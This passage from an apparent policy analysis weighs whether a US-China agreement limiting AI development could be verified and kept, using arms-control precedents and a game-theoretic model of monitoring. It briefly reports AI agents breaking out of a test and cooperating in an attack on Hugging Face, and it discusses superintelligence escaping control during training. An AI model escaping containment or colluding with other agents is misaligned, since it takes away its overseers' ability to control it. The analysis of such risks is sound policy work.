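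China's refusal to join nuclear arms control talks is evidence against the idea that the country that is behind will be eager to sign, because China has stayed out for the very reason that it is behind. But nobody has offered China equality in nuclear weapons. The United States would have to cut its stockpile by more than four fifths to match China's, and it has never proposed anything like that. An AI agreement could come closer to equality, because a ceiling on training runs would be the same for both countries. By the same reasoning, China would probably reject a freeze on the number of chips each country owns, because it would preserve America's huge advantage in compute.

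Small steps may be easier. China already has an agreement with Russia to give notice of missile launches, and it chose to warn the United States and others before tests over the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. The European Council on Foreign Relations suggests a three-way agreement on such warnings. It also suggests a voluntary limit of 700 deployed missiles and bombers per country, which China is unlikely to exceed even if it loads every launcher it has. This would be another limit on something a country doesn't plan to do, and without inspections it might not last.

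China accepts some inspections. According to the white paper, it had received 701 under the Chemical Weapons Convention by the end of 2024, more than any other country, and 508 of them were at civilian industrial sites. The same inspection rules apply to every member, and the inspections don't reveal where China keeps its missiles. Inspections of commercial data centers could meet both conditions, though inspections of military ones might not.

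## Where the comparison with nuclear arms control breaks down

Letting inspectors into a commercial data center is very different from letting them into a missile base, and an AI agreement would differ from a nuclear one in many other ways, though not all of them count against an agreement. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history, along with critics' usual objections: AI has uses throughout the economy, private companies develop it, software is hard to detect, experts disagree about the danger, and the technology changes quickly. Hatz still finds the comparison useful because it can also show which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

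### A danger nobody has demonstrated

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 showed Truman and Stalin that an atomic bomb could destroy a city. More evidence of the danger came in March 1954, when an American hydrogen bomb test exploded with about two and a half times the expected force and the fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat some 80 miles away. The outcry helped start the campaign for a test ban.

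No event has demonstrated the danger of superintelligence the way Hiroshima demonstrated the danger of nuclear weapons. The attack on Hugging Face showed that AI agents could break out of a test and work together, but people contained it, so a skeptic can cite it as proof that people can handle such incidents. This room for doubt makes an agreement harder to reach, because the less worried government can block it. A demonstration big enough to convince everyone might itself be the catastrophe an agreement is meant to prevent. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests that governments will accept a smaller verification burden for AI than for nuclear weapons while AI security remains a low priority, though that may change as the risks become more pressing.

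### Harm that nobody chooses

Accidents aside, a nuclear weapon does no harm until somebody decides to use it. Americans therefore have much less to fear from a warhead in Montana than from one in Siberia. But if superintelligence escapes human control, it makes little difference to Americans whether an American or a Chinese company built it. This gives the two countries a stronger shared interest than they have in nuclear arms control, and is the best reason to think an AI agreement could be easier.

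An AI agreement also has to cover more than use. The superpowers could keep thousands of warheads and concentrate on never using them, but an AI system might escape during training or testing, before anyone has decided to use it, so a promise about use would come too late. A government that is confident of controlling its own AI will see it as an ordinary weapon, in which case the shared interest largely disappears.

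### Private owners and ordinary uses

When the superpowers scrapped missiles, hardly anyone outside the arms industry lost money. Limits on AI would cost companies, their investors and their customers a great deal, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge about their draft agreement. Friedman adds that an American president couldn't simply order the limits, because private companies own the laboratories and data centers, courts would hear their claims, and Congress controls federal spending. China can direct its companies more easily, but he thinks it is much less suited to independent audits and to honest disclosure of anything connected with its military.

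Private ownership makes limits on AI more expensive, but it may make inspections safer, because a foreign inspector would usually learn less of military value at a company's data center than at an army base.

### Files instead of warheads

American inspectors could watch the Soviet Union destroy its medium-range missiles and count them, but nobody can prove that every copy of an AI model has been deleted, because a model is a file that can be copied.

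Hatz cites the philosopher Toby Ord, who found that Soviet spying undermined the security of the Manhattan Project and expects AI ideas to leak even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos. But Soviet engineers with a stolen bomb design still had to produce plutonium, whereas someone who steals a model's weights needs only enough chips to run it.

AI disarmament is close to impossible once a model has spread. That problem matters much less for a limit on training, which concerns models that don't exist yet. For existing models, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests keeping the weights in a few monitored places, secure even against the developer's own staff. That can't work for open-weight models, and the longer governments wait, the more capable the models that can't be recalled will be.

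### Without a second strike

By the late 1960s, each superpower could suffer a surprise nuclear attack and still destroy the attacker, because enough of its missiles would survive in submarines and hardened silos. This second-strike capability made small violations fairly harmless. If Russia had secretly kept 100 warheads above New START's limit of 1,550, it still couldn't have disarmed the United States. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues, who argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable to such retaliation.

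An AI agreement might lack the safety margin of nuclear arms control, where a country that misses a violation can usually still retaliate. If a few months' lead in AI were decisive, the country behind would have no way to strike back, and one undetected violation could decide the outcome. But if that country's nuclear submarines stayed hidden and its missiles still worked, it could still retaliate, and the AI lead would be worth much less. Nobody knows whether advanced AI could find the submarines or disable the missiles. This uncertainty alone makes an agreement harder, because a government may not want to risk its survival on the answer.

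Equality between rivals could also make an AI agreement harder to enforce, the opposite of its effect in the Cold War. In a model by Gan, a follower that is six months behind needs 12 months to catch up with a leader that has stopped, partly because it has less and less to copy. If the follower had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it from cheating would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring. These figures come from an illustrative scenario, but the reasoning is sound: rivals of similar strength have less time to react to each other.

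### Faster than the negotiators

The first talks on limiting long-range missiles took 30 months, during which the United States began deploying missiles with several warheads each. AI could change even more in that time. If better methods keep halving the compute needed to train a model of a given ability every eight months, a limit on training compute proposed at the start of such talks would, by the end, allow a model that would have needed about 13 times the limit when they began.

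Inspection rules can take even longer. The International Atomic Energy Agency didn't settle on its model inspection agreement until the early 1970s, thirteen years after its founding, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025).

An agreement can also weaken after governments sign it. Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips during a pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that cheats could catch up. In the same scenario, the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months to under six after two years. After about 19 months, the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs more than the agreement is worth, or after about 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. Limiting the number of chips as well would slow this process, but China would probably refuse a freeze while it has so few chips.

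### Why inspections can be dangerous

Most of these problems would shrink if each country could inspect the other's laboratories. Rivals seldom allow such inspections, even though an arms race is very expensive for both. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that this is because an inspector who sees enough to rule out cheating may also see enough to help plan an attack.

In their model, an agreement has to meet two requirements. Inspections must be open enough that a cheat would probably be caught, and closed enough that the inspecting country isn't tempted to exploit what it learns. Call the least openness that deters cheating *τ*ₘᵢₙ and the most that the inspected country can safely allow *τ*ₘₐₓ. An agreement with inspections is possible only if

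*τ*ₘᵢₙ ≤ *τ*ₘₐₓ.

Suppose an agreement requires inspectors to have a 90% chance of detecting a violation, but any access that gives them more than a 60% chance would also reveal where to aim missiles. Then no agreement is possible, even if neither country wants to cheat. An agreement requires more openness when a country could cheat quickly or gain a lot by it, so a limit of zero warheads requires more than a limit of 100. Countries will accept less openness at sites that contain other secrets.

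The model also implies that if inspections revealed only whether a country was complying, an agreement would always be possible, however much a country could gain by cheating. With perfect inspections, the other country would see the cheating at once and could respond just as it would have without an agreement. Neither would be worse off for having signed, and both would save the cost of the race. So the prospect of a decisive advantage doesn't by itself rule out an AI treaty, though Aschenbrenner's argument implies it might. But this result depends on near-perfect inspection, which is more plausible for missiles than for software.

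Coe and Vaynman test the idea on three periods:

- Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could easily count, but not aircraft, because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Inspectors could have checked the factories, but Britain feared they would also discover how small its stocks of war material were.
- By 1996 Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended. It still obstructed inspectors, because Saddam Hussein feared that visits to his palaces would help the United States overthrow him. That fear was reasonable, since the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams.
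- In the 1980s the United States proposed that inspectors could go anywhere at any time to check for medium-range missiles, then realized that it couldn't accept this itself. The two superpowers settled for narrower inspections, including a sensor at a factory gate that could identify a banned missile without revealing the details of others.

These arms races account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases show that exposure can prevent an agreement that would have benefited both countries. Coe and Vaynman chose the cases for their variety, so we can't infer from them how often exposure is the main obstacle.

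### What an inspector would see in a data center

Frontier data centers are hard to hide because they are huge and take a long time to build. Countries could therefore agree on the number and size of large data centers with little need for inspectors. An agreement on how to use them would need more inspection, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions.

An inspector who entered a data center might learn a company's training methods, see customers' data or find a way to steal a model's weights. American cloud companies also do computing for the Pentagon and the CIA. If the two countries were threatening to sabotage each other's AI projects, a map of the building would also help them carry out the sabotage.

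Governments could reduce the exposure by keeping large training centers away from military computing, as both *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* and Katzke and Futerman recommend. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes devices that would let only a brief, checkable statement of compliance leave a closed data center. These devices resemble the sensor at the missile factory, but they would reveal nothing about data centers that lack them.

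Katzke and Futerman accept that arms control for AI in general would probably fail, because military and civilian systems look alike and both will be widespread. They are more hopeful about superintelligence, since a project to build it would stand out by its size and a country could keep it separate from everything else. This is plausible for a purpose-built government project, but today's frontier companies train their most powerful models to sell them, so an inspector couldn't easily tell a superintelligence project from the next commercial product. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control gets harder if developers can spread training over many sites or need much less compute.

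The MIRI draft avoids having to determine what a training run is for by banning every run above a set limit. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the 1930s, a ban on all motor vehicles, civilian and military. This would have been much easier to check than a ban on tanks, but it would have badly damaged the economy.

### The biological weapons treaty

Other treaties resemble an AI agreement in ways nuclear treaties don't. In November 1969 President Nixon ended America's biological weapons program without asking for anything in return. He said such weapons had "massive, unpredictable and potentially uncontrollable consequences", which is similar to what people now say about superintelligence. But he gave up very little, because the United States had nuclear weapons to deter its enemies and didn't want poorer countries to learn how to make a cheap alternative.

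The Biological Weapons Convention followed in 1972, with no inspections. Two years later the Soviet Union set up Biopreparat, an apparently civilian organization that employed at least 30,000 people and secretly worked on weapons. Western governments learned how large it was only when one of its scientists defected in 1989. Its second most senior scientist, Kanatjan Alibekov, later wrote that he and his colleagues hadn't believed Nixon. American restraint was real, but the Soviets couldn't verify it, so it did little to reassure them. An American AI pause that China couldn't verify might also fail to reassure China.

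The Soviet Union continued its biological weapons program even after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 of its own people. Soviet leaders evidently thought they could tolerate such accidents, and a government might think the same about AI.

In the 1990s, governments tried to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* notes that American drug companies lobbied against the inspections because they feared losing trade secrets. The United States rejected the draft inspection agreement in 2001. The paper proposes inspecting only the largest clusters of AI chips to avoid similar opposition.

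### The chemical weapons treaty

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which governments signed in 1993, shows that inspectors can work inside a private industry. American chemical companies helped design the inspections and supported the treaty. A company can cover sensitive equipment if it satisfies the inspectors in some other way. For one group of common industrial chemicals, a plant must declare itself if it makes more than 30 tonnes a year, and inspectors can visit if it makes more than 200. The MIRI draft's two training limits work similarly.

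By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. But Syria, which joined in 2013, handed over its declared stock and went on using poison gas. Any member can demand an inspection of a suspicious site at short notice, yet none did so in the treaty's first 25 years.

The Chemical Weapons Convention could survive some cheating because chemical weapons rarely decide wars between well-equipped armies. Secret work on superintelligence might matter far more than secret chemical weapons would, so an AI agreement would need better inspections than the convention's.

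### The ozone treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited CFCs, chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Governments signed it before scientists had settled what caused the hole in the ozone over Antarctica, which shows that they don't always need a disaster like Hiroshima before they act. Countries that stayed out lost access to trade in CFCs, and a fund helped poorer countries switch to other chemicals. Every member of the United Nations eventually joined. An AI agreement could similarly offer chips and money to countries that join.

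The protocol also deals with the problem of speed. Scientists review the evidence at least every four years, and a two-thirds majority can tighten the limits on listed chemicals for every member without a new treaty. Under the MIRI draft, by contrast, the United States and China would both have to agree to any lasting change.

Phasing out CFCs was affordable because they had substitutes. DuPont, the largest producer, could sell the replacements, and the US government expected the benefits to far exceed the costs even if America acted alone. Cheating could also be detected in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists reported a rise in emissions of one banned CFC, which other researchers traced largely to eastern China, and the emissions soon fell. A forbidden AI training run leaves no such trace, and nobody has an affordable substitute for a decisive military advantage.

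### Which precedent fits which agreement

AI has, or may have, every feature in the left-hand column.

| Feature of AI | Nuclear weapons | Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Experts dispute the danger** | No | No | No | Partly, in 1987 |
| **It can harm its maker without anyone choosing to use it** | Rarely | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| **Private companies own much of the technology** | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
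| **Giving it up costs a great deal** | Yes | No | No | No |
| **A stolen sample is enough to make endless copies** | No | Yes | No | No |
| **A secret violation could be decisive** | Only if arsenals were tiny | Unlikely | No | No |
| **Violations are hard to see from outside** | Sometimes | Yes | Yes | No |

Biological weapons have the most in common with AI, which is discouraging because the Biological Weapons Convention suffered the largest known arms control violation. The convention is the closest match for bans on particular uses of AI, such as the promise to keep people involved in military decisions, because nobody can verify compliance with those bans either. The nuclear hotline is still the best model for warnings about accidents.

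The Chemical Weapons Convention is a better guide to limits on development, because its inspectors visit private companies and concentrate on the largest plants. Negotiators could draw on the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, to keep those limits up to date and bring in other countries. It would also be a good model for banning a specific dangerous training method, if developers had a safer one that worked nearly as well.

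None of the four precedents closely matches a full pause in AI development. Governments gave up germ weapons, poison gas and CFCs when they had little use for them or could easily replace them. The superpowers limited nuclear weapons, which they valued highly, but each kept enough to destroy the other. A pause would require the United States and China to stop short of something they may believe could decide the contest between them, and to trust kinds of inspection that have not yet been tried under any arms treaty.

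## Whether cheating could be found in time

An inspection protects a country only if it reveals cheating early enough for the country to respond. Some tools for detecting cheating already exist, and engineers are working on others. The time a country would have to respond is harder to estimate.

### What inspectors would have to check

Nuclear inspections begin with a declaration. A country without nuclear weapons reports how much nuclear material it has and where. Inspectors then check the report by taking measurements, confirming the layout of buildings and keeping the sites under surveillance, as *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* explains. Inspectors of AI chips would similarly need to know whether each country was using its declared chips as it claimed, and whether it had any undeclared ones.

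Undeclared chips are the harder problem because inspectors can prove cheating by finding one secret data center, but no number of searches can prove that a country has none. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) calls this an asymmetric burden of proof, but still says AI verification "may be workable". Inspectors don't need absolute proof as long as they can make secret projects too small or too risky to be worthwhile.

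### Finding the chips

The supply chain is the best place to start looking for cheating. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), so its records and its customers' records cover most of the chips inspectors would need to find. Under Plan A, chip factories, buyers and data centers would all register with their government and accept inspections. Buyers would also need permission to resell chips, as Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* explains.

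Satellites can already find large data centers and follow their construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that company announcements didn't always match what was happening on the ground, so the images would give governments information that official timelines and permits couldn't. Images and electricity use also roughly indicate a data center's size.

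Inspectors could also visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure none are removed. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* says this could begin immediately if governments let the inspectors in.

A less intrusive method is to locate chips remotely. A trusted computer sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must have come from less than 1,500 kilometers away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, suggests using this timing as a first check and asking for video or sending inspectors if something looks wrong.

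### How many chips might stay hidden

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two governments could locate 98.5% of existing chips. According to *Introducing Plan A*, most of them are in giant data centers that use as much electricity as a power plant produces, and investigators would find the rest through customer records. In an interview summarized by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo estimates that about 99% of AI compute is in large data centers that governments could declare.

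Smuggling makes that figure look optimistic, at least for China today. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents, and implies that China had roughly 2 million in total at the end of 2025. Finding 98.5% of those would mean missing only about 30,000, but the range for the smuggled chips alone spans more than a million. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 smuggled chips, and the rest is an estimate of undetected smuggling. An earlier estimate by the think tank CNAS (2025) was just as uncertain, putting the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000.

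Smuggled chips are hidden from Washington, but a Chinese government that wanted the agreement to work could probably find and declare most of them. The estimates therefore show how many chips Washington would have to trust China to declare, which may be far more than China would hide.

The problem should also shrink if smuggling stops. If China's compute grows 3.3-fold a year, like the world's, the chips smuggled by the end of 2025 will make up just under 1% of China's total three years later. But if smuggling grows as fast as that total, the share that Washington can't account for will stay large.

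Plan A assumes that China will hide some chips anyway. In the scenario, a secret Chinese project has about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world has about 200 million at the start of 2029. The AI Futures Project calculates that China would need more than ten years to reach an intelligence explosion with its hidden chips. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's blog quotes its estimate that such a project has less than a 10% chance of both staying secret and progressing fast enough to win. The reader objects that China would gain even if the project failed, because the agreement would slow the United States down.

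But the agreement would slow the United States down whether or not China cheated. The secret project would give China only a small chance of winning, and it would put the agreement at risk. China might still sign in bad faith, as the reader objects, but that doesn't mean it would gain from cheating.

### Seeing what the chips are doing

A country could declare every chip it owned and still train a forbidden model on them, so inspectors need to tell training apart from inference (running a finished model for its users). *Chip Use Verification*, the If Anyone Builds It version of MIRI's treaty text, would let inspectors use cameras, measurements of power, heat and network traffic, and devices on the chips. Inspectors could also rerun some of the operator's declared work on their own chips.

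A data center's operator records everything its chips do, and inspectors rerun a random sample of that work to see whether they get the same results. If 1% of the records are false, a sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰). Inspectors can therefore check a huge data center with a fairly small one, though they also need to know that the records are complete.

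Network taps, devices that copy the data passing through a cable, could help detect cheating. Relatively little data moves between an AI data center and the outside world. In *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya estimates that monitoring this traffic would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, or under $1 million for a $10 billion center. Far more data moves between the chips inside, so taps there would probably have to be phased in.

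Some of the hardware for detecting cheating already exists. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains that an Nvidia chip can prove to outsiders that it is genuine and has the latest security updates. A related technology, confidential computing, can prove what code is running in a protected part of the chip. But companies built these features for customers, and China might not trust a proof that depends on an American manufacturer.

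Other tools are still at the pilot stage. On July 28, 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support work on tools for controlling the pace of AI development, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026). Amodo, a hardware company, is testing taps and reruns on a single rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing is running another trial, in which a government-funded team tries to defeat the safeguards and publishes its findings, including failures. Lucid's trial should be more informative, because a test with a cooperative operator gives little evidence of how the tools would work against a government that wants to cheat.

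*Introducing Plan A* says the technology needed would take one or two years to prepare. Kokotajlo expects the first hardware to cost less than $10 billion and to add between 0.1% and 1% to the cost of each new data center. These estimates come from people who want the plan to happen, and going from one rack to hundreds of thousands of chips could take longer than they expect. Even if the cost were several times higher, it would still be small compared with that of the data centers.

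Scher and colleagues would start their agreement before the new devices are ready, by giving inspectors continuous physical access to the chips. The agreement would then permit more uses of AI as better devices made it possible to check them. Relying on inspectors at first would expose more of the governments' secrets.

### How long a country would have

Suppose that inspectors do eventually find a secret project. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, has worked out how soon they would have to find it in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a working paper from November 2026. The numbers are illustrative. (Anthropic's Claude derived and checked the algebra and wrote the code under Gan's direction.)

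In the model, the follower starts six months behind the leader and secretly breaks a joint pause. Copying the leader closes about a tenth of the remaining gap each month. At first, 81% of the follower's progress comes from copying and the rest from its own research. The follower takes 12 months to catch up, so the leader has that long to find out and respond.

That time shrinks because both countries keep adding chips during the pause. Gan assumes compute doubles every six months, which is close to the recent rate. Research speeds up with the square root of compute, so its speed doubles every year. A follower that cheats a year into the pause can do its own research twice as fast as it could have at the start. Copying doesn't speed up, so the follower's catch-up time falls by less than half, to 8.6 months. After two years, the follower needs only 5.7 months, although the gap between the two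 countries' models hasn't changed.

### What monitoring has to achieve

A country will keep the agreement only if it expects to do worse by cheating. Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if nobody finds out in time.

These payoffs come from simpler assumptions. Survival is worth 1 to each country, and strategic control is worth another 4, which the two share equally unless one of them breaks out successfully. The chance of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Development costs 0.8, and pausing costs 0.2. The payoffs are therefore:

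- Both pause: 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5.
- Both race: 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0.
- A successful breakout: 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2.

Monitoring would uncover a secret project at an average rate of *m* times per month. If the response window is *w* months, the chance of finding nothing in time is e^(−*mw*). When inspectors do find the project in time, the other country starts racing again and the cheat gets only 1.0. So cheating doesn't pay if

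2.5 ≥ 3.2 × e^(−*mw*) + 1.0 × (1 − e^(−*mw*)).

This means that e^(−*mw*) can be no more than 1.5/2.2, or 68%. Taking logarithms, *mw* must be at least ln(2.2/1.5) ≈ 0.383, so

*m* ≥ 0.383/*w*.

If the window halves, monitoring has to uncover cheating twice as fast.

Monitoring also costs each country 27*m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than racing, and neither country will pay more than that for monitoring. So *m* can't exceed 1.5/27 ≈ 0.0556, a rate at which inspectors would take 18 months on average to find a secret project. Monitoring can be both good enough and cheap enough only if

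0.383/*w* ≤ 0.0556,

which means that *w* must be at least 6.89 months. The table shows what happens to the agreement as the window shrinks.

| Months into the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Value of the agreement after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| **6** | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| **12** | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
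| **18** | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| **24** | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

Racing is worth 1.0, so by month 24 both countries would rather race than pay for enough monitoring. The agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9, when the window falls to 6.89 months.

If monitoring costs half as much, a window of 3.45 months is enough and the agreement lasts at least until month 31.8. The model stops there because the pause in the example lasts 36 months, and a country that cheated after month 31.8 couldn't catch up before everyone was free to start again. If monitoring costs twice as much, the window would have to be 13.8 months, but it is only 12 at the start, so no agreement is possible.

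### A 68% chance of missing it

With just enough monitoring to deter cheating, a secret project still has a 68% chance of going undetected until it is too late. Cheating still isn't worthwhile at those odds because a country would lose 1.5 if caught and gain only 0.7 if it succeeded.

That would do little to reassure a president, because a rival might misjudge its chances or value winning more than the model assumes. By the same formulas, cutting the chance of missing a project to 10% would cost each country 5.2 at the start of the pause, more than three times what it gains from cooperating. Even if both countries spent their entire gain on monitoring, they would have a 51% chance of missing a project that began on the first day.

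### How the dates change with the assumptions

Nobody can measure most of these numbers, and fairly small changes to some of them would rule out an agreement. If a successful breakout were worth 4 instead of 3.2 and nothing else changed, the response window would have to be about 12.5 months, so no agreement would be possible even at the start. A government that expects superintelligence to bring a decisive advantage might well value a breakout at more than 4.

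Several other changes would shorten the agreement:

- If the leader takes one month to restart its own program after finding a violation, the agreement lasts until month 14.8. If it takes two, the agreement lasts until month 10.9.
- If the leader expects 55% of the control in an open race instead of half, the date is month 10.8. At 60% it is month 2.9. The follower then gains less by cooperating, so it is more tempted to cheat.
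- The leader can cheat too. Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to this, but the leader's growing compute would shorten that time as well. If 12 months of progress at the original speed were enough for a decisive lead, the agreement would last until month 12.4.

The model's results are more pessimistic because a breakout counts as successful if the cheat overtakes the paused leader, even temporarily. In Gan's example, a leader that waited until the scheduled end of the pause would still be first to build AI that outperforms human scientists in every field, in month 39.6, because its research is so much faster than the follower's. This kind of cheating achieves nothing if only finishing first matters, but it could achieve a great deal if a temporary lead is enough to disable a rival's weapons.

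Cooperation on safety could also make the agreement last longer. If both countries do equally good safety research during the pause, and each can check that the other is doing it, catastrophe becomes less likely and the agreement becomes more valuable. In the example, the agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

The model's figure for the cost of monitoring is not based on evidence. In the model, each country spends 0.86 on monitoring at the start of the pause, more than half of what it gains from cooperating. That seems far too much if Kokotajlo is right that the equipment would add at most 1% to the cost of a data center. But equipment that cheap might not detect cheating fast enough, and the model leaves out both the military secrets that inspections could reveal and the false alarms that could end an agreement both sides were keeping. Monitoring may therefore be limited by what inspectors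 can detect, or by how much each country will let them see, rather than by cost.

### When the punishment is too dangerous to use

Inspections deter cheating only if the other country would respond. In the main example it would, because racing is worth 1.0 and waiting while the cheater advances is worth only 0.6. But the example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. In the scenario Gan uses for the speed of AI development, that chance is 80%.

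If a race has an 80% chance of killing everyone, the leader would rather let its rival go ahead than join it. The rival knows this, so no amount of monitoring deters it from cheating. Safety research during the pause gradually makes a race less dangerous, and after 6.1 months the leader's threat to race becomes believable. The agreement is then workable until month 10.4, when monitoring becomes too expensive.

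A smaller danger doesn't solve the problem either. If a race has a 28% chance of ending in catastrophe, the threat to race is believable from the start, but cooperation is worth less. The agreement lasts only until month 0.1, or month 5.3 if monitoring costs half as much. So the shared danger that gives both countries a reason to sign can also make them unwilling to enforce the agreement. A response less dangerous than a full race, such as sanctions or disabling the cheat's data centers, would help, though Forethought doubts that governments would carry out a threat to destroy data centers.

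Plan A's pause, from 2035 to 2040, would last more than three times as long as the agreement in Gan's main example. Plan A would therefore need much cheaper monitoring, a faster response to cheating or a limit on the growth of compute. Governments could instead renew a shorter agreement several times, though Gan's model doesn't cover this. Renewal might make cooperation easier, because a country that cheated would lose the benefits of every later round.

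### What better methods do to a limit on compute

The compute needed for a given AI system has been halving roughly every eight months, so a stock of chips that is too small to matter when the agreement begins may later become large enough to matter. Nuclear inspectors have a great advantage here, because the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays the same.

Suppose a country hides 30,000 H100s, 1.5% of China's compute at the end of 2025. If better methods keep halving the compute needed for a given capability every eight months, those chips could do as much in five years as 5.4 million could with today's methods. If a pause doubles the halving time to 16 months, they could do as much as about 400,000. The declared data centers would benefit from the same methods, so the hidden project wouldn't narrow the gap. But it could still pass whatever level of capability the agreement was meant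 to prevent.

Faster progress would also leave less time to respond. In Gan's model, if compute doubled every three months instead of six, the agreement would last until month 10.9 instead of 18.9. Better methods that sped up research would probably have a similar effect.

Governments could respond by lowering the limit on training every year or so. But *Introducing Plan A* predicts this will work for a few decades at most, because people will eventually be able to train dangerous AI on the kind of computer a university might own.

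New kinds of hardware might bring that date forward. Another reader of the AI Futures Project's blog thinks analog computers, which use physical processes to calculate directly, might run today's leading models on about 20 watts by the early 2030s. This is speculative, since it depends on scaling up laboratory examples, but it is a good reason to define the limits by what hardware can do rather than by counting particular kinds of chip.

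The alternative is to limit research itself, as the MIRI draft does, but inspectors would then have much less evidence. A new training method may begin as a few pages of mathematics and a small experiment, neither of which shows up in satellite images or electricity use. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews and whistleblowers, which can work but can also be very slow. Biopreparat, the Soviet germ weapons organization, had existed for 15 years when a defector revealed its true size, whereas Western governments in Gan's example would have had 12 months.
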